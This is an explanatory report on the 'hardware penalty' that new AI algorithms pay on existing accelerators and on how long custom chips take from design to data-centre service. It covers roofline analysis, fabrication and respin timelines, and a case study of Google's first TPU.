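# How quickly custom silicon can be built for a new AI algorithm

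## What a hardware penalty is and how its length is counted

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, mostly multiply matrices, and engineers have designed the chips that run them around that operation. A new learning algorithm that relies on something else can run badly on those chips, even if it needs far less computation in total, until someone designs and manufactures a chip that suits it. The efficiency lost in the meantime is the hardware penalty. How long it lasts depends on how quickly a company can turn an algorithm on paper into working chips in a data centre. Published estimates range from nine months to three years, partly because they measure different things.

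### Why neural networks run on special chips

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table, or matrix, of numbers called weights, applies a simple function to the result and passes it on. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the trained network on new inputs, as when a chatbot answers a question.

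A general processor, or CPU, can do all this, but slowly. It can run almost any sequence of instructions, but only a few at a time and over a narrow channel to memory. Engineers developed graphics processors (GPUs) for video games and film, but GPUs also suit matrix multiplication, because it consists of many simple operations that they can perform at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that classified cats; a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs (Hooker, 2020, *The Hardware Lottery*).

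Designers then built accelerators, chips meant for one class of computation, here neural networks, which they run faster or more cheaply than a general processor does. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* (Dean, 2019) draws on Google's experience to describe the properties of neural networks that justify such chips. Neural networks tolerate low-precision arithmetic, so each multiplier can be small and a chip can hold more of them. They use a short list of operations, nearly all of them dense linear algebra, meaning arithmetic on full tables of numbers. They also don't need much of the machinery that CPU designers added over forty years to speed up less predictable programs. A chip for neural networks can therefore do dense, low-precision linear algebra and not much else. This specialization produces the gains, but it also means that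 the area given to matrix multipliers is little used when a program seldom multiplies matrices.

No single chip can train a large network in a reasonable time, as Dean points out, so a design for training has to include the links that join many chips into one machine. Building hardware for an algorithm that changes how networks learn is therefore a larger job than building it for one that changes how trained networks run.

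Nvidia, which makes GPUs, held about 70 percent of the AI chip market in the spring of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were all investing in their own application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). An ASIC is a chip designed for one use, and its circuits can't be changed after manufacture.

### Peak speed, bandwidth and operations per byte

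How well a program fits a chip depends, to a first approximation, on the chip's peak speed, its memory bandwidth, and the program's operations per byte. Peak speed is how many arithmetic operations the chip can perform per second. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes the chip can move per second between its arithmetic circuits and its main memory. In most current accelerators, the main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Operations per byte is how many arithmetic operations the program performs for each byte it moves.

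Engineers call the comparison roofline analysis. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025), in *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook from Google DeepMind, build their treatment of large networks on it, and the book's chapter *All About Rooflines* gives the rule. If the chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, then

time ≥ max (operations ÷ peak speed, bytes ÷ bandwidth).

Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and moves 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or roughly 295 operations per byte. A program that does more operations per byte than this can keep the arithmetic circuits busy and is called compute-bound. A program that does fewer is called memory-bound, and the circuits are idle part of the time while data arrive.

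Few operations do enough arithmetic per byte moved to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. A dot product multiplies two lists of N numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. With two-byte numbers, it takes 2N − 1 operations and moves 4N + 2 bytes, or about half an operation per byte however long the lists get. Matrix multiplication has a much higher ratio because it can use each weight many times. When a batch of B inputs, each a list of D numbers, is multiplied by a D-by-F matrix of weights, the chip performs about 2BDF operations and moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes. If B is much smaller than D and F, the ratio is close to B, so a batch of about 300 inputs is enough to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy.

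An exercise in the chapter considers a batch in which every input has its own matrix. The number of operations is the same as with a shared matrix, but the chip has to move many more bytes because it fetches each weight for a single use. It therefore performs only about 2 operations per byte with 8-bit numbers and about 1 with 16-bit numbers, however large the batch. At one operation per byte, an H100 reaches about a third of one percent of its peak speed. A learning method in which each copy of a network keeps changing its own weights would have this problem. This is one reason to worry about brain-like algorithms, which are modelled on the continual, local changes in a brain.

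Ordinary language models have a milder form of the same difficulty. A model producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time does only one or two operations per byte read from memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey. Companies that serve chatbots batch many users' requests together to raise the figure. The survey adds that the H100 has a higher threshold than its predecessor, the A100, so more of this work falls short of it. Google's TPU v7, a recent accelerator, can perform 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations and read 7.37 trillion bytes a second, according to figures in Tom's Hardware, so its threshold is 626 operations per byte. The batch needed to fill the chip is still only a little over 300, because the TPU figure is for 8-bit weights, which take up one byte each, while the H100's 295 is for 16-bit weights, which take up two.

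Each chip has its own threshold, so an operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another (*KernelSight-LM*, 2026). Whether an algorithm is a bad fit therefore depends on which chip it runs on.

A hardware penalty can come from arithmetic as well as memory. An accelerator does most of its arithmetic in circuits that can only multiply matrices, and slower general circuits on the same chip handle every other operation. In Google's TPU v5p, the vector unit does this other work at roughly 7 trillion operations a second, while the matrix unit of a lesser chip, the v5e, manages 197 trillion. Capsule networks, an image recognition design from 2017, seem to have suffered from this kind of mismatch. They ran reasonably well on CPUs, but on GPUs and TPUs, in Hooker's phrase, performance "falls off a cliff".

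### The penalty against the advantage

The hardware penalty, P, is how many times more an algorithm costs to run on existing chips than on chips designed for it. P cannot be read directly from a roofline. An algorithm that uses a third of one percent of an H100's peak speed does not have a P of 300, because a chip designed for it would replace the idle multipliers with faster memory, which is also expensive. Some slow programs also don't need a new chip. *How to Scale Your Model* says promising designs "routinely fail" either because they cannot run efficiently at scale or because nobody puts in the work to make them do so. That work includes writing good kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation efficiently on a particular chip. P should count only the extra cost that remains after someone has done this work.

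The algorithm's advantage, A, counteracts the penalty, P. A is how many times fewer operations the algorithm needs than its rival for the same result. Suppose the rival runs on chips that suit it, and an operation of the new algorithm would cost the same on chips of its own. On existing chips, the new algorithm then costs P/A times as much as the rival. With A = 100 and P = 10, it costs a tenth as much, so it is already cheaper without new chips. A suitable chip would reduce the cost to a hundredth of the rival's and would be well worth building. With A = 5 and P = 10, the new algorithm costs twice as much as the rival on existing chips and a fifth as much on its own, so it won't be cheaper until those chips exist.

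So the length of the wait decides the outcome only when A is smaller than P. When A is larger, the new algorithm is already ahead, and the wait affects only how soon it improves further. Both numbers are hard to measure in practice. Researchers usually measure A on small problems, and it may differ on large ones. Nobody can measure P directly before the suitable chip exists. If the new algorithm's operations inherently need more data, they will be less efficient than the rival's even on a perfect chip, and the real advantage is less than A.

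The rival will also keep improving. Hooker recalls that when transistor counts were doubling about every two years, the next generation of general chips could quickly overtake a specialised design. If improvements that the newcomer cannot share were to halve the rival's cost every year, a fivefold advantage would be gone in a little over two years. A penalty of 10 that lasts one year is therefore quite a different obstacle from a penalty of 10 that lasts five, but P has the same value for both.

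### Three clocks, and the time before they start

There are three ways to measure how long a chip takes, all counted from the start of design. Time to tape-out ends when the designers send the finished design to the factory. Time to first service ends when the first chips do real work in a data centre. This comes after manufacture and bring-up, in which engineers test the first chips and get software to run on them. Time to fleet ends when there are enough of the new chips to matter compared with the existing stock.

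An invented project shows how far apart these can be.

| Event | Month, from the start of design |
|---|---|
| Researchers publish the algorithm | −12 |
| The company starts to design a chip | 0 |
| Tape-out | 9 |
| The factory delivers the first finished chips | 15 |
| The first racks serve customers | 21 |
| The new chips carry a tenth of the company's workload | 36 |

The company can accurately announce that it designed the chip in nine months, and its finance director can accurately tell investors that the project took three years. A researcher who has been waiting since publication has waited 21 months at tape-out and four years by the last line. The only figure that comes from a source is the gap between tape-out and finished chips, which is typically about six months unless the customer pays a good deal more for speed, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip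 design this year*, a digest of a Reuters report.

Published figures also cover different periods. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took nine months from concept to tape-out, the first clock, where two to three years is usual, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Dean's estimate of 18 to 24 months runs until the chip is installed in a production data centre, the second clock. *How to Scale Your Model* allows two to three years until the first chips become available. Dean's estimate is shorter than HotHardware's usual time to tape-out even though it covers more stages, probably because the two start counting at different points ("concept" can precede the start of a design project by many months) and have different chips in mind, since Dean was writing in 2019.

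When the hardware penalty ends depends on who needs the chips. A company that wants to run a small finished model may need only a few racks, so its penalty ends at first service. Training a very large network takes thousands of linked chips, so the penalty lasts well beyond first service.

None of these ways of counting includes the delay between an algorithm's discovery and the start of design, which is twelve months in the invented case. Companies might let this delay grow because, according to Dean, a chip must usually stay useful for at least three years to repay its cost. Designers therefore have to predict what machine learning will look like two to five years ahead, and a month-old algorithm is a poor basis for that prediction.

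The delay can be very long. Hooker dates backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, to 1963, and argues that unsuitable hardware was a large part of why deep networks won acceptance only decades later. Dean puts more emphasis on computing power in general. He says computers of the late 1980s and early 1990s were too weak for anything beyond toy problems, and that it took two more decades of general progress to change that. If he is right, a chip designed for backpropagation in 1990 would have helped but would still have been limited by the technology of the time, so not all of the delay counts as a hardware penalty in the sense used here.

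### What it costs to begin

Hooker's essay is about ideas for which no one starts building a chip, so the count never begins. She calls it a hardware lottery when an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, and she argues that the cost and slowness of chip-making determine how much risk hardware developers will take. In 2020, she estimated that a next-generation chip took $30–80 million and two to three years to develop. In her account, researchers respond sensibly by treating hardware as given and choosing ideas that run well on it. She admits that the evidence is thin, since it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other machines. Capsule networks show that an unusual design can run badly on accelerators, but not that it should have won.

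Her time estimate still resembles the ones in use, but design costs have risen, at least for the most advanced chips. Designing one can cost roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources in an April 2026 Reuters report, published by TechCentral as *Anthropic mulls building its own AI chips*. Estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) are higher. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports the IBS figure of $725 million for a fairly large 2-nanometre chip, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, the checking of the design for errors. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) attributes the same figure to supply-chain sources, but because the two match exactly, they probably come from the same estimate.

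These estimates may be too high. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* reports that IBS once estimated the cost of a 16/14-nanometre chip at about $310 million and later at $106 million. A similar reduction would lower its 2018 estimate for a 5-nanometre chip from $542 million to around $280 million. The article adds that no design starts from scratch, because companies reuse circuits, models and code from earlier products, but it still accepts the headline figures as the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs. Reuse would probably save less on a chip for an unfamiliar algorithm than on most chips. Its memory connections could come from an earlier product, but much of its software, the largest item in the IBS estimate, would have to be new.

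Half a billion dollars is at least six times Hooker's upper figure, although the two may not cover the same items. Whether that cost deters a company depends on its size. Broadcom, which helps several large companies design their accelerators, had a backlog of AI orders worth $73 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and one design costs less than one percent of that. For customers this large, the cost of a new chip is modest, and doubt about the algorithm is a better reason to hold back. A small company with an unproven idea is in roughly the position Hooker described. It can spend far less on design by using an older manufacturing process, but the chip will be slower or use more power than a leading-edge one, so some of the penalty will remain after it arrives.

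## The steps from a specification to racks in service

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the work of producing a chip into thirteen stages, from planning to volume production. Many of these overlap, but a few can't begin until the previous stage has delivered a physical object, such as a finished wafer. Those few stages set the minimum time it takes to get a chip.

### Design, up to tape-out

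During planning, the company decides what the chip must do and sets targets for its speed, power use, size and cost. Architects then choose the main blocks and simulate different versions to decide how wide the arithmetic units should be, how much memory to put beside them and how much data the connections between blocks must carry. A chip for a new algorithm would differ from existing accelerators mainly in these choices. For example, it might have fewer multipliers and more bandwidth.

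Next, engineers write RTL (register transfer level) code, which specifies what every circuit does at each tick of the chip's clock. Only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL in a modern chip is custom, according to Wong and colleagues. The rest consists of blocks that the company reuses or licenses, such as memory controllers. Licensed blocks arrive already tested.

Engineers verify the RTL with test programs that generate millions of random inputs that the design allows and compare the results with those of a reference model, a separate program that computes the right answers. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a circuit always obeys some rule, but proof software works poorly on wide arithmetic circuits, which take up much of an accelerator. Engineers cover nine tenths of the test cases quickly, but the last tenth can take weeks of specially written tests. Verification takes about half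 of project time, according to the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 engineers by Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70 percent of the total effort.

When the tests have covered enough of the design and no serious errors remain, the team freezes the RTL. After that, engineers have to repeat verification for every change, however small. The parts of a new algorithm that the circuits fix permanently therefore have to be final by then. If the inventors revise the algorithm later, the reference model, the RTL and the tests will all be out of date.

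In physical design, software translates the RTL into logic gates, and engineers use other software to place the gates on the chip and wire them together. In 2019 Dean described placement as the work of large teams, who couldn't consider a radically different layout without badly disrupting the schedule. AI design tools have since taken over some of this work. Before tape-out, the team checks that every signal arrives in time, that the chip stays within its power limit and that the layout obeys the manufacturer's rules.

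The manufacturer's rules come in a process design kit, which takes years to finish for a new manufacturing process. Intel gave its lead customers version 0.5 of the kit for its 18A process in March 2023. Wong and colleagues say real design work typically begins with version 0.5. Version 1.0, for production chips, came in July 2024, and Intel launched its own first 18A processors in January 2026, 34 months after version 0.5. A company in a hurry can avoid this wait by choosing a process already in production, but its chips will be somewhat slower and use more power.

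Companies rarely publish how long architecture, RTL and physical design each take, partly because engineers move back and forth between them. An error found in verification forces a change to the RTL, and a layout in which a signal arrives too late can do the same. The available figures are mostly totals, like HotHardware's for the time to tape-out. In a project that tapes out after 18 months, the share reported in the survey would put verification at about nine months, much of it alongside other work.

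Software development can overlap with almost every other step. Months before the chip exists, programmers can run its RTL on an emulator, a large array of FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. An emulator runs the design at around 50 megahertz, about a thousand times faster than a simulation on a CPU but tens of times slower than a finished accelerator. Programmers can use it to start an operating system, test their code and find errors in kernels. It is far too slow to train a large network, so a learning method that fails only after weeks of training could pass every test on the emulator.

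A team unsure of a new circuit can also have a small test chip made during the design period. Europractice (2025), a service through which small customers share wafers at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, lists a run for November 2026 with an estimated shipping date of 21 January 2027. Customers who want more than 200 chips may wait another one to three weeks. With a turnaround of about two months, a team that starts early can learn from the test chip before the main design tapes out.

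### Why the factory takes months

Production begins with masks, the templates for projecting circuit patterns onto a wafer, a disc of silicon that will hold many copies of the chip. A design for TSMC's 5-nanometre process has about 81 masks, according to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos*. In a survey reported in Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, mask makers expected each mask for 10- and 7-nanometre chips to take about nine and a half days. Much of this time went on drawing the pattern with an electron beam, and newer machines with many beams cut the drawing time per mask from 30 hours to 10. Mask making probably adds about two weeks to the schedule, because a mask shop can work on many masks at once and the factory needs only the first few to begin.

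The factory then builds the chip in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern, deposit material and clean the surface, and an advanced process can have more than a thousand such steps. Each layer rests on the one below, so the factory can't make two at once. The time from a blank wafer to a finished one, the cycle time, is therefore roughly

cycle time ≈ mask layers × days per layer.

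Robert Leachman, an industrial engineer at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that an average factory takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take 0.8. *Moore's Law Slowing?* (McLellan, 2016) reported that TSMC took 0.6 days per layer on established processes, against a goal of one. The table applies these rates to the layer counts in Semiconductor Engineering's article and, for 5 nanometres, to the 81 masks.

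| Process | Mask layers | Days at 0.6 per layer | Days at 1 per layer | Days at 1.5 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | 24–30 | 40–50 | 60–75 |
| 14/10 nm | 60 | 36 | 60 | 90 |
| 7 nm | 80–85 | 48–51 | 80–85 | 120–128 |
| 5 nm | 81 | 49 | 81 | 122 |

Semiconductor Engineering expected 5-nanometre chips to need about 100 layers if manufacturers kept their existing machines. Extreme ultraviolet light reduces that number because it has a much shorter wavelength and can draw some patterns in one exposure instead of several.

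Current leading-edge factories are close to the slow end of the table. Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication, and van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, gives 120 days as typical for a 2-nanometre process. Older processes are faster because they have fewer layers and because the time per layer falls as a process matures. A 28-nanometre chip at TSMC's 2016 rate would spend about a month in the factory.

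Wafers spend much of the cycle time waiting. jms_embedded, a contributor to the chip industry forum SemiWiki, estimated from published figures that machines work on a wafer for only about 5 to 16 hours per layer, or 17 to 54 days for 81 layers. Wafers usually travel in lots of 25, and each has to wait for the others. In Leachman's example, a scanner needs one minute per wafer but keeps the lot for 45 minutes. Lots also queue for machines, and the queues grow as the factory gets busier. A factory could bring its cycle time close to the minimum by lowering its production rate, according to EmbeddedRelated, but its machines are too expensive to leave idle.

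A customer can pay a high price to have its wafers skip the queues. INFICON's *New Metric* distinguishes two kinds of expedited lot, or hot lot. An ordinary hot lot goes to the front of each queue. For the most urgent lots, the factory often keeps machines idle in advance so that the wafers never wait. A contributor to *Durations of process steps?*, another SemiWiki discussion, says the most urgent lots take about two months at 5 nanometres. That is between three weeks and two months less than the 81 to 122 days in the table.

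The same contributor puts the price at $250,000 a day and the total at less than a fifth of the cost of the masks. Sixty days at that rate would cost $15 million, which seems like more than a fifth of the cost of a mask set, so the charge may apply only to the days saved. Another contributor suspects that such prices are partly a deterrent, because production managers dislike disruptions to their schedules. Either amount is small for a large AI company, since Wong and colleagues put the cost of a three-month delay in the billions. The factory offers very few priority places, however, so a customer can speed up the first wafers but not the thousands that follow.

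Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, promises much shorter times. It processes wafers one at a time instead of in lots and claims 50 days for a normal 2-nanometre run and 15 for a hot lot. Fifteen days would be less than the lowest estimate above of machine time alone for 81 layers, so the claim needs proof. Rapidus does not plan mass production until 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* notes that some machines handle fewer wafers an hour when they process them singly, which makes production more expensive and could even slow it.

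### From wafer to rack

After the wafer leaves the factory, a packaging company cuts it into separate chips and, for most large accelerators, mounts each chip beside its HBM stacks on a common base. One of the many steps, adding the metal bumps that connect a chip to its package, takes four days on Europractice's schedule. OODA Loop gives six months from tape-out to finished chips. Subtracting the time needed to make the masks and wafers leaves about one and a half to two and a half months for packaging, testing and transport. Shortages of packaging capacity or HBM can lengthen this considerably.

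Bring-up can't start until the first packaged chips arrive. Engineers run them on special boards, look for errors and measure how fast each chip can go. Some errors appear only at this stage. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes designs in which every block is correct and the software starts on the emulator, but the product fails under real conditions because of how hardware, software and power management interact. An unfamiliar algorithm adds to this risk because engineers have less experience of how its programs will affect the chip.

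Qualification overlaps with the end of bring-up. It includes tests of complete boards with their drivers and operating system, and burn-in, in which engineers run chips under stress so that weak ones fail early. A company can do some of the installation work, such as preparing the racks, power and cooling, while the wafers are still in the factory.

How long this takes depends on how many chips the company needs. At advanced processes, it takes about a year from tape-out to reach a commercial yield, meaning that enough of the chips on each wafer work for production to be profitable, according to Futurum's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. That is about six months after the first finished chips. Mature processes used to take three to six months from tape-out to reach a commercial yield. A company that wants only a few racks for its own use can start earlier by throwing away more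 bad chips.

### What a respin adds

If bring-up reveals an error that software can't work around, the company needs a respin, which means correcting the design and manufacturing the chip again. Engineers call each version a stepping, and the first, A0, rarely goes into production, according to Wong and colleagues. The delay depends on which layers have to change.

A chip has transistors at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above them. Designers scatter spare gates among the transistors so that they can repair some logic errors later by rewiring. Such a repair changes only the metal layers, so the company can reuse its transistor masks. If the factory has set aside wafers with finished transistors, it can start from those. An AI processor can have 19 metal layers, each with a pattern for the wires and usually another for the connections to the layer below, so the metal takes at least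 38 of the 81 masks. At 1 to 1.5 days per mask, this takes about five to eight weeks. Making the new masks and packaging the chips add more time, so the corrected chips arrive about four months after the second tape-out.

An error that rewiring can't repair, such as a memory that is too small, requires a full new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars at an advanced process. Fabrication starts again from bare silicon and takes another six months from tape-out to finished chips. Finding the cause, correcting the design and verifying it again might take a month for a metal-only change and two for a full one, though a difficult error can take much longer. For a new algorithm, the worst mistakes are likely to require a full new set of masks. For example, rewiring can't provide the extra memory bandwidth needed if the architects underestimated the algorithm's requirements.

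Most projects need at least one respin. Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group survey chip engineers every two years. In the latest results, published in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of those working on ASICs and similar chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4 percent in 2024. It had been 24 percent before that and around 30 percent historically, according to Harry Foster, Siemens's chief verification scientist, in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

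Of the 604 participants in 2026, 320 worked on ASICs and similar chips and the other 284 on FPGA projects. If the 320 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about two and a half percentage points either way, so the fall from 14.4 percent is too large to be chance alone. The longer trend is less certain because recruitment changed. The organisers recruited from industry lists until 2022, and in 2024 they began to use a company that supplies screened respondents, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026). But Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) still describes a random sample from industry lists, with 597 participants. The new recruits include more people responsible for whole systems, who may count failures that a circuit designer would not.

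Siemens sells verification software and so has an interest in alarming results, although Foster is careful to say that the data don't support any single explanation. When the 2024 figures came out, Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argued that there were too few leading-edge designs to account for the fall. Especially many participants in the 2026 survey came from CPU, GPU and AI accelerator projects, which makes it more relevant to a new AI chip but perhaps less typical of the industry.

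In the same survey, 75 percent of projects were behind schedule in 2024, up from about two thirds in earlier years. Siemens EDA reports that most were late again in 2026, so published plans are likely to allow too little time.

Programmers can still run most of their software on a failed first version while the factory makes the next one. A company that uses the chips in its own data centres may also tolerate a defect that would make them unsaleable, for instance by writing its programs to avoid the faulty circuit. So the share of accelerators that need a full respin before doing any real work must be well below 95 percent.

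### Dean's estimate and three schedules

Google's first TPU had taken 15 months, and Dean's 2019 estimate was 18 to 24 months. More recent estimates are longer, even where they cover fewer stages. HotHardware gives two to three years as the usual time to tape-out, and adding six months for manufacture makes the total two and a half to three and a half years.

Manufacturing time accounts for little of the increase. Even if a 14-nanometre chip is made at TSMC's best rate, 36 days, it is finished less than three months sooner than a 2-nanometre chip that takes 120 days. Apart from the different starting points, most of the increase must come from longer design work or respins. Dean may also have been thinking of a company that was already designing its next accelerator and could reuse much of the last one.

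The schedules below are in months. The fast schedule allows nine months to tape-out, the same as Jalapeño took, and its wafers go through the factory as a hot lot. The other two allow 18 months to tape-out, which is shorter than HotHardware's usual range because they start with the design project rather than the concept. Few chips work the first time, so the typical schedule includes a metal-only respin. The times for bring-up, qualification and installation are assumptions, as is the division of the design period.

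| Stage | Fast | Typical, with metal-only respin | With one full respin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and architecture | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| RTL, verification and physical design | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Masks (factory) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wafers (factory) | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Packaging and test (factory) | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Bring-up | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Correcting the design | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Manufacturing the respin (factory) | 0 | 4 | 6 |
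| Qualification and installation | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Start of design to first service** | **17** | **35** | **38** |
| **Factory time, which no designer can shorten** | **4** | **10** | **12** |

The full respin takes only three months longer than the metal-only one, because both follow the same bring-up and need packaging. Avoiding a respin saves five to eight months. With either kind of respin, a company willing to use the flawed first chips could reach first service after about 30 months and replace them later.

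If design took no time, the fast schedule would still last eight months: four in the factory and four for bring-up, qualification and installation. A 15-day hot lot of the kind Rapidus promises would reduce that to six and a half. Better design tools can therefore remove at most nine months from the fast schedule. They could save more on an ordinary project, which spends 18 months on design before tape-out and several more on correcting mistakes.

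## A first chip built in a hurry: Google's TPU

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) went from the start of design to real work in a data centre in 15 months, slightly faster than an optimistic schedule for a leading-edge chip today. It is a useful case because the designers later published what they left out to save time and how those omissions hurt the chip.

### The projection that started the project

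*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers had discussed putting GPUs, FPGAs or custom ASICs in the company's data centres since 2006. They decided against it because the few programs that would benefit could run almost free on servers with spare capacity.

They changed their minds in 2013, after a projection that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks did the speech recognition. Jeff Dean, quoted in Gartenberg's *TPU transformation* (2024), recalls this as a rough calculation for hundreds of millions of users. Designing a chip would cost little compared with doubling the data centres, which The Register's *Revealed* (2017) estimated at perhaps $15 billion, assuming 15 major sites at about $1 billion each.

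According to DatacenterDynamics' *Google opens up about its Tensor Processing Unit*, people never used voice search quite that much, but Google soon needed the chips for other neural networks. Google had expected to build fewer than 10,000 but built more than 100,000.

The team aimed for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. Google kept buying GPUs for training, so the new chip only had to do inference. The team started with FPGAs but abandoned them because they couldn't match the performance of the GPUs of the time.

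### What the 15 months cover

The 15 months measure the time to first service, including design, verification, manufacture and deployment, but not the seven years of discussion before 2013. Jouppi, the project's technical lead, says in the talk *ML* (2024) that the project started in late 2013 and the chip was in the factory in late 2014.

The time to tape-out can be estimated by subtracting the later steps from the project's total length. *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016) reports that Google needed only 22 days to get from the first tested chips to applications running at speed in its data centres. Google used a 28-nanometre process, for which masks, wafers and packaging would take about three to four and a half months at the usual pace. That leaves ten or eleven months for design, slightly more than the nine reported for OpenAI's Jalapeño.

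Twenty-two days is much shorter than the four months that the fast schedule allows between the first finished chips and first service. Google's figure may not include the earliest laboratory tests, and it covers only the first chips, not the later 100,000. Google could move this quickly only because the first version worked. "We started shipping the first silicon with no bug fixes or mask changes," Jouppi says in Sato and Young (2017), *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*. One respin could have brought the total to around 20 months.

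### A grid of multipliers and little else

The main part of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 identical cells, each of which can multiply two 8-bit integers. To calculate a layer of a network, the chip first loads a block of weights into the grid, one per cell. The layer's inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each tick of the clock. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the sum from the neighbouring cell and passes the new sum on. Finished totals come out at the far edge. Meanwhile, the chip loads the next block of weights, which takes 256 ticks.

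Engineers call this a systolic array, because data move through it in waves, as blood does when the heart pumps. The TPU has 65,536 cells and runs at 700 million ticks a second, so it can do about 46 trillion multiply-adds a second, or 92 trillion operations if multiplications and additions count separately. Nvidia's K80, a GPU that Google used at the time, had 2,496 multipliers, although these worked on 32-bit numbers.

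The grid saves energy because reading a large memory takes much more power than arithmetic does, and the chip can use each value in 256 cells after a single read. Using 8-bit integers also helps, since multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers.

A large memory beside the grid, with a capacity of 28 mebibytes (about 29 million bytes), holds the inputs, the results of each layer and the running totals. The TPU's compiler, the program that translates a neural network into instructions for the chip, determines in advance which data to keep close to the processor. In a CPU, cache circuits select this data while the program runs. The chip has only about a dozen instructions, and its control circuits take up 2 percent of its area.

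This simplicity saved design time. Jouppi and colleagues point out that control circuits are much larger and harder to design in a CPU or GPU. Engineers could design one cell of the grid and repeat it, and neighbouring cells connect by touching, so there was little wiring to plan. The chip had no caches and no circuits for reordering instructions, which left fewer unusual sequences of events to test. The team also didn't have to invent the grid, since systolic arrays date from the 1970s.

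In early discussions Jouppi proposed a hardwired unit for convolution, the main operation in image-recognition networks. The team dropped the idea after a day because researchers kept changing the sizes of their convolutions. By July 2016 convolutional networks made up only about 5 percent of the TPU's work, so a chip built around them would have suited little of it. Jouppi says it was better to give up the last 10 to 20 percent of optimisation than to have a chip that was obsolete after a year.

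### What Google gave up for speed

Google put the TPU on a card that plugs into an ordinary server through PCIe, a standard connection for add-on cards, and fits in the space for a disk drive. This avoided the delay of designing a new server. The server's CPU sends the TPU its instructions, which made the chip easier to design and debug than if it had fetched them itself. But communication between the CPU and the TPU took time, between 11 and 76 percent as long as the TPU's own work across six of Google's main applications.

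The designers made the largest on-chip memory 24 mebibytes, partly to fit neatly beside the grid and partly to simplify the compiler. For the first 18 months of service, the software used all of it. Programmers then finished a better way to allocate memory, and none of the six applications needed more than 14 mebibytes. The extra chip area had in effect let Google postpone some of the programming.

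The team also left out circuits for skipping zeros "for time-to-deploy reasons". Another group's design skipped multiplications when an input was zero, which was the case for 44 percent of inputs, and this made it 1.4 times as fast on average. The TPU team left out energy-saving features for lack of time, too. At a tenth of full load, the TPU drew 88 percent of its full power on one application, while an Intel Haswell CPU drew 56 percent of its own.

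The compromise that hurt performance most was slow memory. The TPU fetched its weights from DDR3, the ordinary server memory of the time, at 34 billion bytes a second. Jouppi and colleagues estimated how much faster the chip could have been if they had had more than 15 months to build it, using a performance model that differed from measurements on the real chip by about 8 percent on average. Using the K80's faster GDDR5 memory would have raised bandwidth more than fivefold and enlarged the chip by about 10 percent. The chip would have run Google's mix of work 3.9 times as fast, or 3.2 times after allowing for communication with the CPU. More design time could also have raised the clock rate by half, but most applications would have sped up very little because they were limited by memory.

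### How well the hurried chip performed

Google compared the TPU with a K80 GPU and a Haswell CPU, both of which it had in its data centres in 2015. On Google's mix of work, the TPU was about 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as the CPU. It did 29 times as many operations per watt as the GPU and 83 times as many as the CPU, not counting the power used by the server that holds the card. Including the server's power lowers those ratios to 16 and 34.

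The comparison with the CPU somewhat favors the TPU. Google ran the CPU programs in floating point, and rewriting one of them for 8-bit integers made it about 3.5 times as fast. The TPU's advantage in performance per watt, not counting the host server's power, was 41 to 83 times, depending on how the applications are averaged. If all six programs had sped up as much as that one, the advantage would have been 12 to 24 times. Nvidia was also catching up, and by the time Google published its results in 2017, it had the P40, a GPU made on a newer process with about half the TPU's peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

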